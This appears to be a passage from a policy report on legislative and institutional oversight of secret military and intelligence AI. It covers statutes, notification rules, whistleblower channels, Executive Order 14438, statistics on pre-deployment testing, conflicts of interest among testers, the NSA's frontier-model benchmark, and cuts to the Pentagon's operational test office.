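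China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public, so they do not apply to internal military use. Its 2021 Data Security Law leaves military data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. No known public Chinese document sets out an approval procedure like the one in Directive 3000.09, so foreigners cannot tell whether China conducts a comparable review.

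### Four places to put a rule

A government can put the same requirement, such as a duty to log every choice of target, into a general AI law, a separate defence statute, an internal directive or a supplier contract. The choice affects who can repeal the requirement and who can check compliance.

| Legal form | Who can repeal it | Who can see compliance | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One law for all | The legislature | Regulators and courts, if they may see secrets | High: civilian procedures apply even in emergencies |
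| Parallel statute for defence | The legislature | Cleared committees and inspectors, if the statute gives them access | Moderate: the statute can allow short waivers |
| Internal directive | The minister or a deputy | The department, and anyone it must inform | Low |
| Contract terms | The agency and supplier together, or either one when the contract ends | The agency, and the supplier if it can observe the use | Low, unless the supplier withdraws |

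Statutes are slow to pass and can be out of date when they take effect. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. Developers, meanwhile, release new frontier models many times a year.

A legislature can also repeal its own rules. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found provisions in the 2027 bills that would eliminate about 40 reporting requirements and repeal dozens of earlier provisions. But legislators have to do this in a published bill, so an overseer can see the change before it becomes law.

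A directive gives no such warning, and officials may treat legislation as optional when they can act without it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a November 30 memo in which the organisers of the planned command noted that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation they want.

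Contracts can fill a gap in the law. The NSA's revised contract with Anthropic limits the use of the company's tools on Americans' data, according to The Cipher Brief, although the Pentagon had fought the company over such limits. But the people the clause protects are not parties to the contract and will probably never see how the NSA applies it. Suppliers may also tell Congress less. In late 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify and coordinate with the White House when Congress requests information about their work, according to a news item alongside Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

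A parallel statute looks like the best place for the few duties that should outlast a change of minister: to ensure that a person can stop the weapon, have the system keep records, require staff to report incidents, and let someone outside the department inspect all of this. Technical detail fits better in directives because it has to change as the models change. Ordinary government uses, such as deciding who gets a welfare payment, can stay under the general law because the arguments from secrecy and urgency hardly apply to them.

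### Signs of a hollow rule

A rule can have the force of statute and still restrain nobody. An overseer can often spot this in the text or in the first months of its operation:

- The main duty rests on words that nobody has defined. The 2026 NDAA tells the Pentagon to create "governance structures" for AI models and to rate them by risk, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that it leaves both terms open.
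- The scope leaves out the systems most in need of checking. The same law counts an AI system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and leaves out systems still in research or testing. A hacking model that 40 specialists use would escape the required assessment.
- The body in charge has no resources, and outsiders cannot tell whether it exists. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee by April 1, 2026, to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. It provided no dedicated staff or budget. On June 30 no public document showed whether the committee had been formed.
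- Officials have to justify caution but not haste. In a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth required a signed explanation for every rejected request, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Delay can cost lives when drones attack, but if approvals need no matching explanation, a nervous official will find it safer to approve.
- Waivers have no end date. A waiver that lapses after 90 days makes someone defend it again, whereas an open-ended one can quietly become the rule.

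## Getting information out of secret programmes

An overseer who has found the right rule still has to learn what the programme is doing. In military and intelligence work, the officials who run a programme usually decide who may know about it. Overseers therefore depend on legal duties to disclose and on insiders willing to talk.

### Who learns of a programme, and when

Classification is the most basic control. An official marks a document secret because its release could harm national security. Readers then need a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning a work-related reason to see it. The Pentagon also sets up special access programmes for its most sensitive projects, which admit only people on a list. It must report on these programmes to the congressional defence committees every year and notify them 30 days before it starts a new one. But the defence secretary can keep details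 from the full committees and give them only to each committee's chair and senior opposition member.

Covert actions, operations abroad in which the government hides its role, have separate rules. Under the U.S. Code, the president must make a finding, a formal decision that the operation is necessary, before authorising one. The president normally reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can tell only the Gang of Eight: the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service (2006) dates this exception to 1980, when Congress also limited reports on covert action to the two intelligence committees.

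Small briefings protect secrets. If each person who hears a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 8 per cent with eight people and 33 per cent with forty, roughly the size of the two committees combined. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) explains that the duty to notify Congress is subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

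A lawmaker briefed on a secret programme without staff may be unable to judge it. In 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A briefing on an AI model would leave most senators in the same position, because they would need an engineer to tell them which questions to ask.

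Committees also sometimes ask for information and get none. Stack and Vandenbergh (2023) report that Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, promised to cooperate with a House inquiry into military aid for Ukraine but then did not appear, despite a subpoena.

### Military and intelligence authority

Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs the armed forces, and Title 50 covers intelligence work, including covert action. Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of a foreign port. If the CIA runs the agent as a covert action, the president must sign a finding, and the intelligence committees normally learn of it beforehand. If the military's Cyber Command runs the same agent, the Pentagon may be able to treat the break-in as a "traditional military activity", which the covert action law exempts. The defence committees then hear about it, usually afterwards. The Congressional Research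 Service points out that the military often reports such operations as part of a larger campaign, although they share many of the risks of covert action.

The U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation. Whether an operation counts as sensitive depends largely on the Pentagon's own estimate of risks such as retaliation and collateral effects. The next section of the Code sets the same deadline after forces use a cyber weapon. The committees hear about other offensive operations in quarterly briefings.

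Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that the 48-hour rule for sensitive operations does not tighten oversight of some preparatory work, such as entering an enemy's network ahead of a conventional attack. An AI agent could spend weeks inside such a network, deciding for itself where to go next, and Congress might learn of it only from a line in a quarterly briefing.

### Six legislatures compared

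Most other countries' legislatures have weaker rights to learn about a particular operation. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied who could lawfully be notified of an operation by an autonomous cyber weapon, meaning software that can start an attack without a person approving it at the time. They scored legislative bodies in six countries on five dimensions.

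| Body | Legal access to secrets | Can compel evidence | Closed sessions | Public findings | Remit over AI or military cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after review by the prime minister | Yes, but not ongoing operations |
| US: intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | Partial |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | No | No | No | No | No |
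| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Government must inform it but can refuse | No | Yes | Limited | No, intelligence services only |
| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | Limited | Yes | Limited | Not ongoing operations or the instructions for them |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covers the signals agency, but not particular operations |

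Five of the six bodies have some legal access to secrets and can meet in private. Malik and colleagues at first found this encouraging, but changed their minds after checking whether each body could learn of a particular operation. Australia's committee may not review any specific operation, whether past, present or planned. Britain's may examine an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is not part of an ongoing one, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of their own government. France's delegation may not see ongoing operations, and Germany's panel has no authority over the army's cyber forces.

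They conclude that, of the six, at most the US intelligence committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for operations under Title 50. They think governments agreed to share secrets on condition that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress. That would explain why the same statute often grants the access and sets the limit, but they cite no record of such an agreement.

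Malik and colleagues scored the bodies from the text of the statutes. To check the scores, they had three separate instances of a language model score the same bodies, adding a sixth, direct question about particular operations. All three instances gave the same score in 30 of 36 cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.82 overall. It was only 0.24 for the power to compel evidence, so that column of the table is the least reliable. On the sixth question, all three instances answered yes for the United States, partly for Germany and no for the other four. Instances of one model can easily make the same mistake, and Malik and colleagues accept that this check does not replace a second human coder.

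The scores describe legal rights, but what a committee learns in practice also depends on the officials it deals with. A cooperative minister may tell a committee with few rights a great deal, and an official like Esper may withhold information even from one with strong rights. Malik and colleagues also overlook the 48-hour notices when they write that no US committee sees a record of each deployment. Those notices improve the American position somewhat but leave the count at one. The comparison excludes China because no Chinese institution has a comparable mandate.

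### The 72-hour notice

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a cleared committee soon after they authorise an autonomous cyber weapon. It would work as follows:

1. A government authorises such a weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools are exempt.
2. Within 72 hours, the government notifies the committee. It confirms that it has established who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment, and that someone assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It also describes the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leaves out the underlying evidence.
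3. The committee questions the technical staff who carried out the internal review, in closed session.
4. The minister may postpone the committee's full review while the operation is running, but must give reasons and must let the review go ahead when the operation ends. Canadian law already has a similar rule.
5. The committee publishes its finding with the secrets removed.

A government's failure to notify would trigger a separate duty to report. The proposal's main advantage is that its deadline starts at authorisation, while the American 48-hour deadlines start only after an operation, which may come months later. Somebody outside the executive would hold a record from the first week, even if nobody could examine it fully for a year. In the United States, Congress could achieve most of this by amending the law on quarterly cyber briefings to require a report on each deployment.

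The proposal depends on the government's honesty about when the duty applies. Malik and colleagues would attach the duty to the authorisation. They admit that if it began only once officials had made an internal finding about command, officials could avoid it by never making the finding. Officials could still call an attack tool defensive, or sign one authorisation that covers thousands of break-ins. A law could limit the use of such broad authorisations by requiring a new notice whenever the targets, the model or its permissions change.

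The notice would not let the committee stop an operation, because the committee gets no veto and a fast operation could be over within 72 hours. The notice would also cover only cyber weapons, so software that picks targets for bombers would need a separate rule.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work to look for problems. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, then investigate the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because patrols take a lot of time and mostly find nothing. US law nonetheless calls for something closer to a patrol. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional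 Oversight Manual* quotes a 1946 act that directs committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over agencies.

Routine inspections ("patrols") suit classified AI better than oversight that relies on complaints ("fire alarms"). Complaints reach overseers only if the people harmed notice the harm, know its cause and are free to speak. A traveller flagged by a secret model may know only that border guards keep stopping her, and the staff who could explain why may face prison if they tell her.

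Regular inspections are expensive, though, and committees have few people who can inspect a model. Malik and colleagues suggest that a mandatory notice could alert the committee to problems and help it decide what to inspect. They know of no direct test of this idea in the oversight of secret programmes, and busy legislators might file the notices unread. A committee with a small staff could reserve regular inspections for the systems that could do the most damage, and rely on insiders to report problems with the rest.

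### Inventories, auditors, insiders and the press

Public inventories are free to read but leave out most secret work. US civilian agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses, while intelligence agencies are exempt and the Pentagon need not list individual uses. Even agencies that must publish may do it badly. According to Just Security, the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement arm, ICE, have not met the minimal standards that apply to them.

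Anyone can file a freedom-of-information request, but freedom-of-information laws generally exempt classified documents, and a US agency can refuse even to confirm that a document exists. India's law almost entirely excludes some organisations, including the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO). A citizen could request the logs of the DRDO's cyber defence model only if they related to an allegation of corruption or human rights violations.

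Audit offices can get information about secret programmes because they have staff with security clearances and can trace spending. Britain's National Audit Office audits the intelligence agencies' accounts. The Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress, has a right to most agency records but cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. An auditor may discover that a ministry paid for tests that nobody ran, but judging the quality of tests that were run takes different skills.

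Whistleblowers can report things that invoices don't show, but their protection depends on whom they work for. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* describes two US statutes that protect contractors' employees, including those on Pentagon contracts. Under these statutes, an employee may tell a member of Congress about a suspected breach of the law or a specific danger to public safety. An employer who fires her for doing so may have to reinstate her with back pay. Neither statute applies to the intelligence agencies.

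Intelligence staff have a narrower route under a 1998 law. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Employees may contact the committees directly only if they first notify the agency head and then follow instructions on how to make contact securely.

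In 2019 an inspector general found a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress past the deadline. The committees knew to ask for it because the inspector general told them it existed. A more compliant inspector general might not have told them, so dismissing inspectors general also weakens the whistleblower route.

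Reporters can reach programmes that none of these channels reach. The public learned who was behind Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, mainly from journalists, and only years after its release. Malik and colleagues write that nobody briefed a congressional committee before the attack. Outsiders can hardly confirm this, because a briefing to the Gang of Eight would have been secret. Reporters also depend on sources who risk prosecution, and their stories usually appear too late to change the operation.

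### Executive Order 14438

A congressional committee that cannot get test results from the Pentagon can ask the company that built the model. Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on November 20, 2026, gives the White House a say in how the company answers. The order covers all federal contractors and their subcontractors. There are roughly 100,000 contractors, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026).

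President Trump has ordered federal contractors to immediately tell the White House and the agency they work for about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must withhold any communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's power to keep certain government deliberations confidential. Agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of companies that disobey, or barring them from new ones. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) notes that the order sets no time limit for the privilege review and does not define a congressional request, so an email from a junior aide might count.

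Suppose a committee asks a supplier why its targeting model failed a test. The test report may well fall outside the privilege. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* suggests that ordinary contract records and deliverables do not become privileged just because they relate to government work. An email in which an official discusses whether to field the model anyway is more likely to be privileged, and it may be what the committee most needs. The White House would also learn what the committee was looking for before the committee got an answer.

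The administration argues that agencies must be able to discuss sensitive matters with contractors in confidence. Otherwise, officials will be "chilled" from sharing information and will rely on contractors less, according to the order's text in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. The order also accuses some congressional leaders of harassing companies. The request for advance notice has some merit, because the privilege belongs to the government and claiming it does little once a company has handed over the documents. Earlier administrations also expected contractors to consult them first, as Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026) points out, but the threat of punishment in an executive order is new.

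Critics object that a president cannot cancel a company's duty to answer Congress. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional". The order does not change the law on subpoenas, and a company that wilfully defies one can be prosecuted for contempt. Holland & Knight cite the case of the former Trump adviser Peter Navarro, in which a court held that believing a document to be privileged does not excuse ignoring a subpoena. The intelligence committees could also cite a note in the U.S. Code that provides for them to receive, on request, information held by an agency or any "person paid by" it, which seems to include an AI supplier.

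The president's authority over contractors may be harder to challenge. *The Common Law Powers of the Presidency* finds that most courts have let presidents impose conditions on contractors if the conditions contribute in some way to economical and efficient procurement. Trump's order repeatedly cites efficiency. Congress could amend the procurement law to narrow that power, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* explains, but Trump could veto the amendment.

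Until a court decides, companies have reason to side with the White House. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority*, describes their choice as one between an immediate threat to the business's survival and contempt proceedings later. The current Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a company for following the president's instructions, but Steptoe's *New Executive Order Puts Federal Contractors At The Center Of Congressional Oversight* (2026) warns that a later one could, because the time limit for charges runs past the 2028 election. The order leaves employees' whistleblower rights intact, so an engineer may be able to tell Congress information her employer has withheld.

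As of December 4, there were no reports of a court ruling on the order. On December 3, two Democrats who will chair oversight committees in January sent Trump a letter asking him to rescind it. The Los Angeles Times' *Democrats ask Trump to rescind executive order on federal contractors* (2026) describes the letter as having little legal effect. Steptoe's lawyers think litigation is highly likely.

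### Telling a full disclosure from an empty one

An agency can meet a duty to disclose and still tell the committee almost nothing. For example, it could report only that it used AI-enabled cyber tools this quarter, after review and in line with the law, which gives the committee nothing to check. A more useful notice would state that on March 3 a named general authorised version 4 of an agent to enter the networks of two ports for 30 days, and that in 200 trials the agent strayed outside the permitted network six times. The committee could check each of these details and might find that the agency had lied.

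The U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees the results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons every quarter, but only in "aggregated" form. If one weapon in 50 fails its review, the committees need to know which one it was and whether anyone used it, and the totals may not show that.

Malik and colleagues argue that a false written summary is easy to write, but that several people struggle to keep up the same false story under repeated questioning. A committee can question the engineer who ran the trials and the officer who approved the system in person and separately, asking each how often the agent strayed and what they did about it. If the officer has never heard of the six failures, the review was probably a formality.

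An oversight committee should also ask the agency for a count of what it has held back. A report on 12 systems may look thorough if the committee doesn't know that the agency runs 40. The agency can keep the details of the other 28 secret and still state their number, with a reason for each omission and a date when the committee may ask again.

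## Testing systems before they are used, and choosing who tests

A committee that obtains a complete test report still has to work out whether the tests could have revealed the worst faults and whether the testers wanted to find any. The first is harder to judge for AI than for a rifle, because a model can behave well in thousands of trials and then fail in a situation nobody tried.

### Four checks before use

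Suppose an army wants a drone that recognises and attacks military trucks. The developer's engineers first test the software on labelled images and simulated flights, and count how often it mistakes a bus for an army truck. They can run millions of trials and inspect the code, so they are well placed to find programming errors and gaps in the training data. But they also choose the test images, and often only the company and the office buying the drone see the results.

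In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone in realistic conditions, with smoke, jamming and a mock enemy who tries to fool it. This can reveal that the software works but its operators misread the display or trust the software too much. In the United States, the armed services run these tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983, oversees the most important ones and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Trials on a range are expensive, so there may be only a few dozen.

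Senior officials may then review the whole plan, as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. They can ask whether the drone should fly over towns at all, but they rely on evidence others have prepared, and few people outside the department see the reasons for their decisions.

The last check is a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers ask whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty bans it. To answer the first question for the drone, they need error rates from the tests, which show how reliably it distinguishes trucks from ambulances. A review can block a weapon that is unlawful by design, or set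 conditions on a weapon's use, such as barring it from towns, but it cannot settle in advance whether a particular strike will be lawful.

Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and outsiders know of a regular procedure in only a minority of the treaty's more than 170 parties. In Britain, military lawyers carry out the reviews. China and Russia are also parties, but outsiders know little about their reviews. The United States never ratified the treaty, though Pentagon policy requires similar reviews.

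### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the army wants to show that the drone picks the wrong vehicle less than once in 1,000 attacks. Testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the result is about 0.05. A drone that fails once in 1,000 attacks would therefore get through all 3,000 trials without failing only about one time in 20, and a worse drone would do so less often. So if a drone passes every trial, statisticians say they have 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the drone is that safe, because that chance also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

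When a drone passes every test trial, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the highest failure rate consistent with the results, at 95% confidence. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be nearly 3 in 100. If the drone fails once, the testers need about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the original claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 attacks. Even a drone that meets this standard could hit about 50 wrong vehicles in a war with 50,000 attacks.

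The trials also have to be independent. If the army flies the drone 100 times over each of 30 similar scenes, and the drone's mistakes depend mostly on the scene, the army learns little more from the 3,000 flights than it would from 30. After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 1 in 10.

Testers must also decide what counts as a failure, which is difficult for AI agents that act in many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, gives a civilian example in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, and can miss a huge mistake it made along the way. A military cyber agent that disabled the right server but damaged a hospital's network in the process would pass such a test.

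### When an old result no longer applies

The 3,000 trials covered one version of the drone in one range of conditions. If engineers retrain the model to recognise a new kind of truck, the drone may also respond differently to other vehicles. Repeating every trial after each monthly update would be impractical, but the army can rerun the simulated tests automatically, fly a smaller number of new trials, and restrict the updated drone's use until it has more evidence. The lawyers should also repeat their review, because it relied on the old error rates.

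A new setting causes similar trouble even if the model stays the same. A drone that passed its tests in a desert may fail in snow, or in a country where ambulances resemble the army trucks it learned to attack.

An enemy who adapts is a harder problem, because the calculation is valid only if failures happen by chance. Suppose a pattern of tape makes the drone ignore a truck, and something like it appears in one natural scene in a million. Testers will almost certainly never see it, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every truck, and the drone will fail nearly every time. Armies therefore also need red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Even if one red team finds nothing, another with different skills or more time might.

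### When the tester wants the system

Testers who want a system to pass can get a good result without lying. They can choose easy scenarios, or decide after a failure that the trial was invalid. If the standard is no failures in 3,000 trials, ruling a single failed trial invalid can turn a fail into a pass.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict for two decades. It already ran the country's nuclear weapons programme when a 1954 law required it to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s, its scientists updated an official estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident. The new figures were much worse, and the Commission did not release the work until 1973. At hearings in the early 1970s, experts from its own laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the Commission assumed. Congress split the Commission in 1974.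 Safety regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while development and weapons work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split gave the new regulator little authority over the weapons plants, and the Department of Energy went on regulating most of them itself. In 1988, after serious safety and contamination problems at several plants became public, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise the department on plant safety. The board's staff have security clearances and can inspect the plants. The energy secretary must respond publicly to the board's recommendations but can reject them. Britain gives its civilian regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, more power. It licenses the sites that make British warheads, although it does not regulate the warheads' design.

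These arrangements show that outsiders can inspect secret military sites without giving away secrets. But civilian regulators in both countries mostly check the buildings and processes, and leave checking the weapon itself to its makers. An overseer of a targeting model mainly needs to test the model's design.

### The NSA as tester and customer

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models creates a similar conflict. Under the order, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability to decide which ones to label "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government early access to those models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*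 notes that developers still decide when to release a model.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a company that declines to join the programme can still be given the label, based on a test it cannot see or contest. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the NSA for both setting and applying the standard, because no outside expert can catch its errors.

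The NSA also wants to use the models. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, has set up a joint task force to get companies' models onto top-secret networks quickly and safely, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models", as ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports. The NSA is therefore judging whether models are dangerous hacking tools while looking for good hacking tools for itself. It could go easy on a supplier it depends on, or use a high score to keep a model from others while using it itself. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but outsiders don't have the records they would need to check.

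Another limit of the benchmark is that it measures only how well a company's model can hack. An overseer also needs to know whether the NSA's own use of that model is reliable and lawful. Kosiba promised that a human would "double-, triple-check" for compliance with the law, which leaves the checking to the agency itself.

### How the framework has worked since August

At a closed meeting on August 4 about the finished framework, the White House told companies that it would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, from testing. The exemption covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government can still test these models after release, but attackers will also have access to them by then.

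Later that month, Kosiba did not say whether early access had begun. The White House has since refused to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite an agreement the two reached in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The fullest account of the practice is VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), which names no sources. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. It also asked leading developers to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, though it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory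 regime and considers it smart, proactive governance.

If he is right, the tests have consequences, unlike those in many voluntary schemes. But the government would then be blocking models in secret under an order that disclaims any power to license them. Nobody has published which models it stopped or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA prevented serious harm or misread the test results.

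### What is left for the civilian centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has a smaller part in this framework. The order requires the agencies in charge only to consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the centre's parent institute. In May the centre had agreements with all five major US developers. It also convenes a task force of experts from several agencies on AI's national security risks. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

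Scale AI recently developed DualChem with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale kept the test data away from the models because they can learn the particulars of a widely shared test. It still published overall results, which suggests that the NSA could also publish some findings without releasing its questions.

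The centre is poorly placed to challenge the government. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the centre more money and influence, but critics fear officials will alter or mute its findings.

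The White House has already shown its power over the centre's leadership. In the spring, a new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware noted in May that the centre lacked permanent legal standing. Georgetown researcher Jessica Ji points out in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) that it also lacks the companies' staff and computing power.

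### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's operational test office has a firmer legal basis, but the defence secretary could still shrink it. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save more than $300 million a year and said the office did redundant work that the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted the same order as a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The GAO's cut is larger partly because many of those posts were empty.

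Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports the GAO's findings. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although some left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route for new weapons. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. The GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops as a result, which is somewhat reassuring, but with fewer testers such a fault is also less likely to be found.

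The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of an article in Responsible Statecraft. In early December there were no reports that Congress had made a final decision. But by August 2026 the office had already lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

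The office also removed its annual reports from public view, although the law requires it to publish them. A Pentagon official said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of US weaknesses. The risk is plausible, and the Biden administration had also tried to restrict the reports before backing down. But Congress and the public used them to learn which weapons did not work. The Senate committee's defence bill would give the office, which is now much smaller, new work on autonomous weapons.

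### How much risk to accept

A test measures a failure rate, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the push for military AI is lowering that standard. They contrast this push with the early nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more than the ordinary risks of life, which he put at about 100 deaths per million people a year. He thought experts in a democracy should estimate the risk and let society decide how much to accept.

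Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over that decision. They say these groups invoke a race with China and speculative threats to humanity to justify rapid adoption. They say the groups also use engineering terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough, loosely, which makes weak evidence look rigorous. They argue that this could leave the United States with unreliable systems that its enemies can exploit.

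The Pentagon's recent conduct supports part of this argument. In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He wanted to accept more risk when buying weapons so that soldiers would face less in combat. Because Hegseth is a political appointee, his choice fits the complaint about missing public debate better than the complaint about technologists.

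Hegseth's reasoning is also the best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West, because soldiers can die while they wait for a weapon that works. Suppose a system that shoots down drones would save m lives a month, and testing delays it by d months. Let q be the chance that testing finds and fixes a serious flaw, and L the number of lives the flaw would have cost. Testing then saves more lives than it costs if

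q × L > m × d

Suppose a system would save 10 lives a month. During a six-month test, 60 people would die whom the system would have saved. If the test has a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw that would kill 200 people, it saves only 40 lives on average, so it does more harm than good. If testers could do the same work in two months, the delay would lead to 20 deaths and the test would be worthwhile, which is a reason to give the test office more staff. In practice, testing is largely how the army learns how many lives a system would save. Who bears the risk also matters, since a faster release may protect soldiers while exposing civilians to a system that misidentifies them.

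Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A tired analyst may misidentify one convoy, whereas a flawed model can make the same mistake in every unit that uses it. But a commander who must choose between the analyst and the model needs to know which makes fewer mistakes, so testers should measure both error rates.

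### In-house, civilian and outside testers

No tester combines full access with full independence.

| Tester | Access to secret systems | Main weakness | Who usually sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, armed service or intelligence agency | Full, for its own systems | Its superiors want the system | The department, and others if a law requires it |
| Pentagon test office | Broad | The defence secretary can cut its staff | The defence secretary and Congress |
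| Civilian government centre | What agencies and companies share | Small budget and little job security | The government, and the public if the centre publishes |
| Outside research centre or private evaluator | What the client allows | It depends on the client for work | The client, and sometimes others |

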